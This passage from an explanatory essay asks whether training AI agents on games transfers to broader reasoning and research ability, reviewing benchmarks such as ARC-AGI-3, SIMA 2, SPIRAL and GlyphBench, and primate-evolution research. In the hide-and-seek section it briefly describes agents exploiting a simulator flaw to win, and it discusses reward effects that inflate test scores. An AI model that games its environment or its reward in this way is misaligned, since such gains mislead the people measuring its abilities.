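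The choice of language strongly affects which games a tester draws. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the Stanford language but only six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. Each extra bit in a game's description halves its chance of selection, so a tester using Ludi would draw tic-tac-toe far more often. Choosing a language therefore means deciding which games count as "simple", and the score measures general ability only relative to that decision. Schaul and colleagues accept that a narrow language would test a narrow set of skills.

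François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how much skill it has. If two agents win 80% of their matches at a new game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000, Schaul and colleagues' measure gives them the same score as long as the time limit is long enough for both, while Chollet's rates the first as much more intelligent. Chollet also tries to exclude knowledge that designers built in or that an agent picked up from similar tasks, since either can produce a high score without much learning. His approach is closer to what AI research requires, because experiments are expensive, but it is hard to apply to language models because their developers seldom disclose all the training data.

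### Agents trained on many games

In 2021, DeepMind tested the effect of training on many games with XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the maps and the games. After playing about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, its agents earned some reward on every test level that a person could solve. They also played games they had not trained on, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag, fairly well without further training. Earning some reward is a weak test, however, and every game had the same controls, physics and format for telling the agent its goal. XLand is good evidence that practice on many games helps with new games from the same family.

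*SIMA 2* (2025), by a Google DeepMind team, tests an agent on more varied games. The agent is built on a small version of the company's Gemini model. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The team trained it in seven commercial games and three research environments, first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. The commercial games include No Man's Sky, in which the player explores planets, and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a goat.

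The team held out two games completely, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points on each. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. On their first attempts, people who had never played either game completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. Strict time limits partly explain these low scores. The human players improved so quickly that the team stopped counting them as beginners after two or three tasks.

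Practice on many games can't explain most of SIMA 2's advantage over SIMA 1, because SIMA 1 had also trained on many games. The largest change was the addition of Gemini, which already had knowledge of things like campfires and could read unfamiliar menus. But without game training, the small version of Gemini succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at only 7.0%. It seems that Gemini supplied general knowledge and game training taught the agent to turn that knowledge into movements and clicks.

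The SIMA 2 team did not report how Gemini without the game training did on the two held-out games, so its results can't show how much the training helped there. They also can't show whether training on ten environments was better than training on two. NitroGen's comparison is more direct, because on unseen games it beat models that had not been trained on its collection of other games. Skills like navigation and menu use probably transfer between games, but an AI research agent has little use for them. Training on games also lowered SIMA 2's scores in coding, mathematics and science.

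In a second experiment, more relevant to learning, the SIMA team let the agent practise ASKA without human demonstrations, while Gemini rated videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the agent improved with each round of training until it scored above 50, the threshold for success, on every task. On some tasks it scored higher than the human recordings used for comparison. The agent had learned parts of a new game from its own experience, but Gemini was judging its success, and it is much easier to judge whether a campfire has been put out than whether a research finding is sound.

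### From "almost certain failure" to a perfect score

In their 2026 paper, Togelius and colleagues argued that language models could not do this kind of learning at all. If a language model plays a game it has not seen before, they wrote, "the result is almost certain failure", as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. They thought text was the wrong kind of training data because it contains few sequences of game situations and actions, and that apparent successes in well-known games depended on elaborate harnesses people had built for those games.

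Togelius and colleagues proposed a test of general ability in which an AI must learn any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person needs, without having trained on them. Popular Science reports that one curiosity-driven agent may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out completely new mechanics in under 10 hours.

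ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games without instructions, appeared in March 2026 and measures a smaller version of the same ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, set up a small game studio to make 135 new games for it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a grid of coloured cells with at most seven possible actions. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games differed, they asked whether one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate solutions. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

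The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the level's score is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the earlier ones taught.

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.10%. The foundation stops a run after five times the typical human number of actions, so completing a level as slowly as the rules allow still earns about 4%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that the models completed very few levels. This fits the claim by Togelius and colleagues, although the claim did not stay true for long.

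| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Before September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Before September | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

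The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry from one move to the next. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapted one is probably better for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. A model's score with the standard harness therefore depends heavily on how well it takes notes, a skill that is useful for research but different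 from working out how an unfamiliar game behaves.

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, it learned more efficiently than people. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems might solve the games but would need much more exploration. However, the score counts only actions in the game, not computation. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for finishing.

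Togelius and colleagues were therefore wrong that a language model would almost certainly fail at any unseen game. ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether a language model could learn the top 100 games on Steam as quickly as a person. Its games are turn-based and deterministic, and usually take people a few minutes. Many commercial games run in real time, have 3D graphics and take tens of hours to finish.

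### Where the ability came from

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that practice on games produced the ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether it did. Even if the test games are private, a developer can generate many similar ones and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this concern by reporting that when the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC-AGI test, the model's reasoning used the test's number code for colours, although nobody had given it the code. The model had evidently seen a lot of material about the test in training.

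Specialised systems can also do well. Tufa Labs won a separate contest for systems that could run offline with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes entries in its contests as purpose-built. The contest used different games, so Tufa Labs' score can't be compared exactly with the scores in the table, but it suggests that a system designed for this one kind of game can score highly without being general.

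The way the models play suggests that programming ability matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra used a compact, code-like notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take next. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, another to predict patrols and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

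Other researchers have measured the benefit of writing rules down as code. In *Schema* (2026), an agent that recorded what it had learned as a program completed one level in 279 actions, while an agent that kept notes in prose took 1,219 and kept returning to the same rules. *Tycho* (2026) found a smaller advantage across the 25 public games. Its best method using program-based models completed 166 levels, nine more than direct reasoning, with about 20% fewer actions. The public games are easier than the private ones, and many runs got full marks on them, which may hide part of the difference.

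Turning observations into an exact rule and then testing its predictions is also useful in AI research. Models may have learned to do this from programming and mathematics and then applied it to games. If so, ARC-AGI-3 would be useful for measuring the ability even if playing such games did nothing to create it.

### Was the Minecraft run about games or coding?

The same question arises with the Gemini agents that completed Minecraft's main quest. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, and no advice on how to do it. Each was a general-purpose coding agent with the tools it uses for software work. It typically ran a program for about half a minute, read the text output and wrote the next program.

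The software library removed much of what makes Minecraft difficult for a machine. It provided the exact positions of nearby blocks and creatures, including those behind solid rock, and planned routes around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. Gemini had also learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, and the researchers say the run does not test whether it can play a game it has never seen.

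Much of what the agents did well was good software engineering. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a fault in the library's crafting function, and a helper function containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs. Another piece of shared code, which made leftover programs stop themselves, appeared in 1,519 programs. To find the underground portal to the dragon, an agent threw two objects that fly towards it, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room. This took good programming, but experienced Minecraft players use the same method, so the model may have learned it in training.

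The agents were much less efficient than good human players. They died 605 times, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. Four agents played for 27 hours, a total of about 109 hours of play, while a typical person takes 45 hours to finish the game. The agents also played on the Easy setting. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, so it is unclear how often the same set-up would succeed.

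The run is strong evidence that a general coding agent can pursue a goal for more than a day in a complicated environment, but weak evidence that practice on games helped, because knowledge of Minecraft and programming skill could account for nearly all of the result. It would be more informative to test the same agents on a new game with a similar library but no guides or discussions that the model could have read. Even then, isolating the effect of game training would require comparing otherwise identical models with different amounts of it.

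The dragon fight is the part most like research, because the agents had to abandon an approach that wasn't working. They attacked for hours before one of them pointed out, about 21 hours into the run, that ten crystals kept healing the dragon to full health. This is common knowledge among players, so the model had probably read it, but it did not use it until long after it was needed. The agents then changed their plan, destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study never made a comparable change of direction. One likely reason is that the Minecraft agents could read the dragon's health as a number and see that their attacks had achieved nothing, whereas a research agent has to work out for itself whether its results are good.

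## Does training on games improve reasoning elsewhere?

The Minecraft run and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether practice on games makes a model more capable. To find out, researchers can test a language model on mathematics or other problems, train it only on games, and test it again. Several groups have done this since 2025 with models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models companies use for AI research.

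### How a language model learns from a game

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources such as wood and gold. Kuhn poker has only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Training on it works like this:

1. A program deals the cards and describes the situation to the model in text. For example, the model holds the jack and its opponent has bet.
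2. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a move in a fixed format. The program reads only the move.
3. The program updates the game and describes the new situation to the other player, which is the same model playing the other side.
4. When the game ends, the program applies the rules and gives the winner +1 and the loser −1.
5. The training software subtracts the average result for that side of that game. The difference is the advantage.
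6. If the advantage is positive, training makes everything the model wrote as that player more likely, including its reasoning. If the advantage is negative, training makes it all less likely.

Step 5 corrects for any difference between the two sides' chances of winning. Suppose the player who starts in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the other player averages −0.4. A win then has an advantage of 0.6 for the starting player and 1.4 for the other player, for whom winning is harder. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

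Training rewards the model for winning games and doesn't grade its reasoning. Researchers hope that careful reasoning wins more games, so that training reinforces it and the model then reasons more carefully about other things. In poker, for instance, a model that holds the jack may learn to compare what it would lose by folding with what it would lose by calling. Working through cases this way also helps with mathematics.

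*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) changed parts of this procedure, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on single positions instead of whole games. In Snake, the model was given a 10×10 board with two snakes and had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it was given two pictures of an object and had to say whether it had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format.

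Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept SPIRAL's three games but had GPT-4 read the reasoning and adjust the advantage:

new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts during the game. A win with a game advantage of 0.6 counts as 0.8 if both scores are 1, but as 0 if both are 0. This is meant to reward reasoning like "compare the expected payoffs" over reasoning like "kings usually win". However, the model then learns partly from GPT-4's scores for its reasoning, so any improvement may not be due to the games alone.

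### Gains on outside tests

Training on very simple games can produce large gains. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base 400 rounds of training on their three games, with no mathematics questions. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Another copy, trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, reached 39.7%. Imitation therefore produced more than half of the gain without self-play, though the copy may also have learned something from the larger model's games about how a better model reasons.

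Liu and colleagues used another language model to identify particular reasoning habits in the games and mathematics answers. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics answers. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers, probably because fewer mathematics problems need it. These results fit the idea that habits carry over from games to mathematics, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

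Xie and colleagues' results were much less even. After training on both Snake and Rotation, their model improved from 54.9% to 81.7% at reasoning about pictures of 3D blocks and from 44.8% to 57.1% at geometry. On mathematics problems with images, it improved only from 47.7% to 50.6%. They stress that the training included no equations or worked solutions, but the instructions for Snake, which GPT-4o had helped write, contained some mathematical advice, such as calculating distances to find the nearest apple. Snake training raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with this advice and by only 0.3 points without it.

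They also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. Nearly all of that lead comes from one test, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8%. The model it was built from scored 45.6% on the same test, which suggests a problem with how MM-Eureka presented its answers. MM-Eureka was about two points ahead on the other geometry test.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison with ordinary training in *GlyphBench*, using the same recipe to train one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on games, one on mathematics and one on coding. The game copy was trained on 100 tasks, including puzzles, mazes and small arcade games, all shown as grids of symbols. On new levels of those tasks, its average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1.

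Creus Castanyer and colleagues then tested all three copies on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a library of automatically generated puzzles that Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built. The untrained model scored 56.0%, the coding copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the game copy 63.5%. The game copy's lead over the mathematics copy is small, and it reversed when answers had to be much shorter. The mathematics copy was also trained on 100 fixed problems, while the game copy was trained on new levels throughout, so variety may have mattered more than anything particular to games. Each copy came from a single training run, and a repeat could easily change a difference of about one point.

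### Reasoning Gym's odd result

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time and tested whether the gains transferred to other categories. Their "games" category consists of 18 puzzles, such as small sudokus. Training on games raised the model's score on a held-out game only from 0% to 3.3%, but it raised the score in algebra from 23.8% to 45.6%, and in "cognition", which involves finding and applying rules, from 11.6% to 24.7%.

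The small gain in games and the large gain in algebra come from separate experiments with different tests, which partly explains the contrast. The untrained model scored 0% on games in one experiment and 8.4% in the other, and its algebra scores were 5.0% and 23.8%.

The held-out game may also have been too hard to show much improvement. Stojanovski and colleagues tested 50 problems in each of three runs, so 3.3% is about five correct answers out of 150. Training on algebra or logic also changed the model's score on games by less than one point. A model this small may be unable to solve most of these puzzles however it is trained, in which case its score on them can't show what else it has learned.

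Neither point explains why algebra improved. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the games taught the model to satisfy several constraints at once, which is also useful in algebra. Alternatively, the model may only have learned to finish its reasoning and put the answer where the checking program reads it. Training gave a reward of 0.2 for the right format and 1 for a correct answer, and the reward for games rose quickly and levelled off early, as one would expect if the model learned the format and little else. Training on algorithms raised the algebra score even more, to 52.9%, which means much of the benefit was not specific to games.

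The gains were uneven, so formatting probably doesn't explain all of them. After training on games, the model improved by only 2.7 points on problems about graphs (networks of connected points), and its score on ARC puzzles fell from 6.5% to 4.3%. Training another copy of the model with rewards for format alone would show how much of the algebra gain formatting explains.

### Where the gains disappeared

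Other studies found limits to transfer. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simplified versions of either Tetris or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training on Sokoban improved the model's play on larger Sokoban boards and at Tetris, and raised its score on a block-stacking test of planning by at least 10%. Neither game improved its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries.

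In the GlyphBench experiment, training on games also did not improve the model's performance in mathematics or software engineering. Its score on recent competition mathematics went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on the related SWE-bench Pro it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

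SPIRAL's gains shrank when another group tried to reproduce them. Feng and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' code on the same model and found no improvement on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and a fall from 50% to 45% on another competition. Across the eight tests used in both papers, the average score in Feng and colleagues' results rose from 33.1% to 37.5% after SPIRAL training, less than half the gain in the original paper. Their own method, Stratagem, averaged 43.3%, a little below what Liu and colleagues had reported for SPIRAL. The two groups used different hardware and may have tested the models differently. The samples are also small. Stratagem doubled the AIME score from 10% to 20%, but this was only three more correct answers out of 30.

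| Study | Model | Training | Outside test | Before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Three text games | Eight reasoning tests | 34.0 → 44.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, SPIRAL rerun | Qwen3-4B-Base | Same games | Same eight tests | 33.1 → 37.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, Stratagem | Qwen3-4B-Base | Same games, GPT-4 scoring | Same eight tests | 33.1 → 43.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Snake and Rotation | Mathematics with images | 47.7 → 50.6 |
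| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Puzzle games | Algebra | 23.8 → 45.6 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Puzzle games | ARC puzzles | 6.5 → 4.3 |
| *lmgame-Bench* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Sokoban or Tetris | School mathematics, database queries | No transfer |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 game tasks | Reasoning Gym | 56.0 → 63.5 |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 game tasks | Competition mathematics | 78.6 → 78.4 |
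| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 game tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 9.6 → 7.2 |

### Did the games teach a skill or draw one out?

A model may know how to solve a problem and still fail because it answers too hastily, rambles or ignores the required format. Training that corrects these habits raises its scores without teaching it any mathematics. We should take seriously the possibility that training on games works this way, because some models improve even when their rewards carry no information.

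In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The second result alone is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a great deal from the correct answers.

Random rewards favour wrong answers as often as right ones, but they can still strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping in GRPO, which limits how far training can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.9 can fall no further than 0.72, but the limit doesn't restrict how far it can rise, because a 20% rise would take it past 1. For a word with a probability of 0.1, the limit applies in both directions.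 Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style like computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

Researchers still disagree about this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers. Other researchers calculate that clipping has too small an effect to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

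*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much a model can improve without being told which answers are right. Game experiments need the same kind of control, in which a second copy of the model trains on the same games for just as long, but a coin toss decides each reward. Only the difference in improvement between the two copies is due to information from the games.

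The comparison should include models from several families, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards, which raised Qwen's scores, did little for a Llama model or made it worse. It should also use tests written after the model's training, since most of Qwen's gains vanished on the 2025 AIME. Finally, the untrained model should be prompted in a way that lets it perform well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format greatly lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models, which makes any later training look more effective. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with standard evaluations of the same models. They argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

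Of the game studies, only *Play to Generalize* reports a control with random answers. Xie and colleagues trained one copy of the model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. It averaged 49.4% across mathematics, geometry and block pictures, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 62.3% for the copy trained with the right moves. This is good evidence that the model needed correct feedback from the game to improve.

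Most of the improvement was on the block pictures, where the score rose by nearly 28 points. MM-Eureka, trained on mathematics, improved by a similar amount on the same test. When very different kinds of training all produce similar improvements, the model was probably close to having the ability already. The higher score isn't evidence that the game taught a new skill, because correct feedback can also draw out an old one.

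Liu and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out an effect like that of random rewards, because training against an opponent who moved at random did not help. But a player can still beat a random opponent by playing well, so this control differs from random rewards. The training also collapsed, so the result doesn't show what random rewards would do in a stable run.

Other figures in *SPIRAL* suggest that much of the gain came from drawing out abilities the model already had. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against a Gemini model than a program that moved at random did. In a dice game that was not part of the training, its win rate rose from 0.2% to 97.6% after it practised only tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has no dice, so the model most likely learned to take part in a game properly. A version trained to follow instructions, but not on these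 games, also won 97.6% of the time.

In GlyphBench, a similar change may explain much of the improvement on Reasoning Gym. The untrained model ran out of space in 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained copy in 6.5%. If half of the answers it now managed to finish were correct, that would add about 8 points, slightly more than the total gain of 7.4. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that mathematics and coding practice also made the model run out of space less often, so finishing more answers can't explain the differences between the three copies.

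For a developer, drawing out a hidden ability may be as useful as teaching a new one. But it helps less when earlier training has already drawn that ability out, and the leading companies have already trained their models heavily to reason and follow instructions. SPIRAL raised the average scores of three base models, which had not had this later training, by 10.5, 10.1 and 8.0 points. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason by 1.4. The DeepSeek model started at 60.4% and had less room to improve, but the Llama model started at 23.9%, the lowest of the five, so lack of room can't explain its small gain.

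### How much of the gain leaves the game?

A transfer ratio compares a model's improvement outside the game with its improvement inside:

transfer ratio = gain on the outside test / gain on the game

Xie and colleagues' model improved from 47.4% to 71.9% on new objects in Rotation, a gain of 24.5 points. Its score on mathematics with images rose by 2.9 points, or about 0.12 points for each point gained in Rotation. If that ratio held all the way to a perfect score in Rotation, the total gain in mathematics would be about 6 points.

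The answer depends heavily on the outside test, so a single ratio for "reasoning" would hide the differences between tests. The same model has a ratio of about 0.50 for geometry and 1.09 for block pictures, which resemble the objects in Rotation more closely than most mathematics problems do. The model had also practised Snake, so Rotation may explain only part of the result.

The ratio is also misleading when the gain inside the game is very small. Dividing Reasoning Gym's 21.8-point gain in algebra by its 3.3-point gain in games gives 6.6. That figure is high partly because the games gain is so small, and it combines results from two different experiments. A useful ratio needs the same trained model in both measurements, comparable scales, and a game score from levels the model hasn't practised.

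### From mathematics and coding to AI research

None of these studies measured AI research ability, so nobody can calculate a transfer ratio for it. No model had to choose a research question, design an experiment or decide whether a result was sound.

Gains in coding would be the best substitute, because agents at OpenAI still fail at much of the work of building research software, but the evidence is mixed. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the score on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short functions from a description, rose from 67.9% to 77.4% with SPIRAL and 77.9% with Stratagem. HumanEval dates from 2021, though, so a recent model may have seen its problems before. GlyphBench training produced no clear improvement on SWE-bench, which is closer to real research engineering because a model has to find its way around a large existing program. Even a reliable gain in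 coding would cover only part of the job, as the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed.

Mathematics scores are a weaker proxy for research ability. Research requires calculation and careful analysis of cases, but the questions on a mathematics test are clear and have one right answer, so the test doesn't measure the judgement that research agents most lack.

Games resemble research more closely in requiring a series of decisions, each with consequences that the player can observe. If training on games teaches models to handle such decisions elsewhere, they should improve on other tasks that take many steps. The results so far are mixed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that *lmgame-Bench* found gains on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, but their own model did not clearly improve on SWE-bench, where it had up to 50 turns to fix each fault. Testing whether games improve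 research itself would require a trial that measures research directly.

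## Does interaction with other agents build general ability?

A Sokoban puzzle stays the same however well the player learns to solve it, but an opponent who is also learning keeps getting harder to beat. Some researchers think this makes interaction with other agents a better route to general ability than any fixed set of tasks. The idea comes partly from biology, where scientists have long disputed whether primates became intelligent because they had to deal with each other.

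### Did social life make primates intelligent?

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, started from a puzzle. Apes can solve difficult reasoning problems in the laboratory, but they seem to have little use for such reasoning in the wild. He spent two months watching gorillas and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use probes to fish for termites, but they learn this by imitation or trial and error. Humphrey proposed that apes need their reasoning for dealing with each other:

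1. Young primates learn practical skills from older ones, so it pays to have a long childhood and live in a group.
2. Members of the group compete for food and mates, but they also need the group to hold together.
3. To do well, an animal has to predict how others will respond to its behaviour. Humphrey compared this to chess, where each move has several possible replies.
4. Animals that outwit the others leave more offspring, so each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last.

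He called the last step an evolutionary "ratchet". Outwitting rivals gets harder as a species becomes more intelligent, but finding fruit doesn't. He expected the process to stop when social disputes took up too much time.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those with larger social groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. However, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used a much larger sample and found that social life did not predict brain size once they allowed for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because they have to remember where the fruit is. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a method that allows for the time brains take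 to adapt and found that both diet and social life affected brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life correlates with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. But correlations can't show which came first, since larger brains might allow animals to live in larger groups.

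González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model of brain evolution. Each simulated female spends some of her energy on her brain, which lets her learn skills for getting more energy. She uses these skills alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mixture of these challenges to see which would produce brains and bodies of human size. The best fit was 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperation, 10% competition between pairs and almost no competition between individuals.

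Cooperation made brains smaller in the model because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition sometimes set off an arms race, but this could collapse because energy became so hard to get against large-brained rivals that the benefits of a large brain no longer justified the energy it used. All the skills in the model are for getting energy, so it leaves out social skills that help an animal win a mate. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a newer version in which large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility. Humphrey's hypothesis is still plausible, but the evidence does not establish it.

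Even if he was right about primates, the argument doesn't apply directly to AI. The human brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy at rest, so evolution would have favoured a large one only if it brought a large benefit. AI developers choose the size of their networks and are already willing to pay for very large ones. Interaction would have to help AI in another way, by giving it better problems to learn from.

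### Hide-and-seek

Leibo and colleagues (2019) used the term "autocurriculum" for a series of problems that agents create for each other. An agent that has solved a fixed task has nothing left to learn from it, but when agents compete, a good strategy found by one gives the others a new problem. Self-play in Go also works this way, but only creates problems about Go. Researchers hope that competition in a richer world will produce a wider range of skills.

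Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues tested this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an area with walls, boxes and ramps, and they could grab objects or lock them in place. The seekers could not move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The hiders earned +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps even though they earned no reward for doing so.

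| Games played | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to get over the shelter's wall |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
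| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but the seekers then learned to ride on boxes. This worked because the simulation let an agent move while standing on a box it was holding, which is impossible in the real world. Competition therefore rewards any trick the environment allows, whether or not it is useful elsewhere.

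Competition alone was not enough. Training failed when Baker and colleagues cut the batch used for each update from 64,000 short pieces of play to 16,000. When they varied the layout less between games, the agents discovered fewer strategies.

Baker and colleagues then measured transfer with separate tests of abilities such as navigation, construction and remembering objects that were out of sight. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained to explore out of curiosity and agents with no earlier training. On several tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or reached a higher score, but the differences were "not drastic". After hundreds of millions of games, they had only a modest head start on tasks in the same simulated world. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. This limited transfer matters more for general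 ability than the impressive sequence of strategies, because an agent that can barely reuse its skills with the same boxes is unlikely to use them in research.

### Planning and dialogue in Diplomacy

In hide-and-seek, the agents cannot talk. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player usually needs allies to do well, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. Meta described a program that plays the full game, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). Cicero has separate parts for planning and dialogue:

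1. It predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner chooses a good move in response and works out what it would like its ally to do.
3. A language model writes a message that fits those intended moves.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

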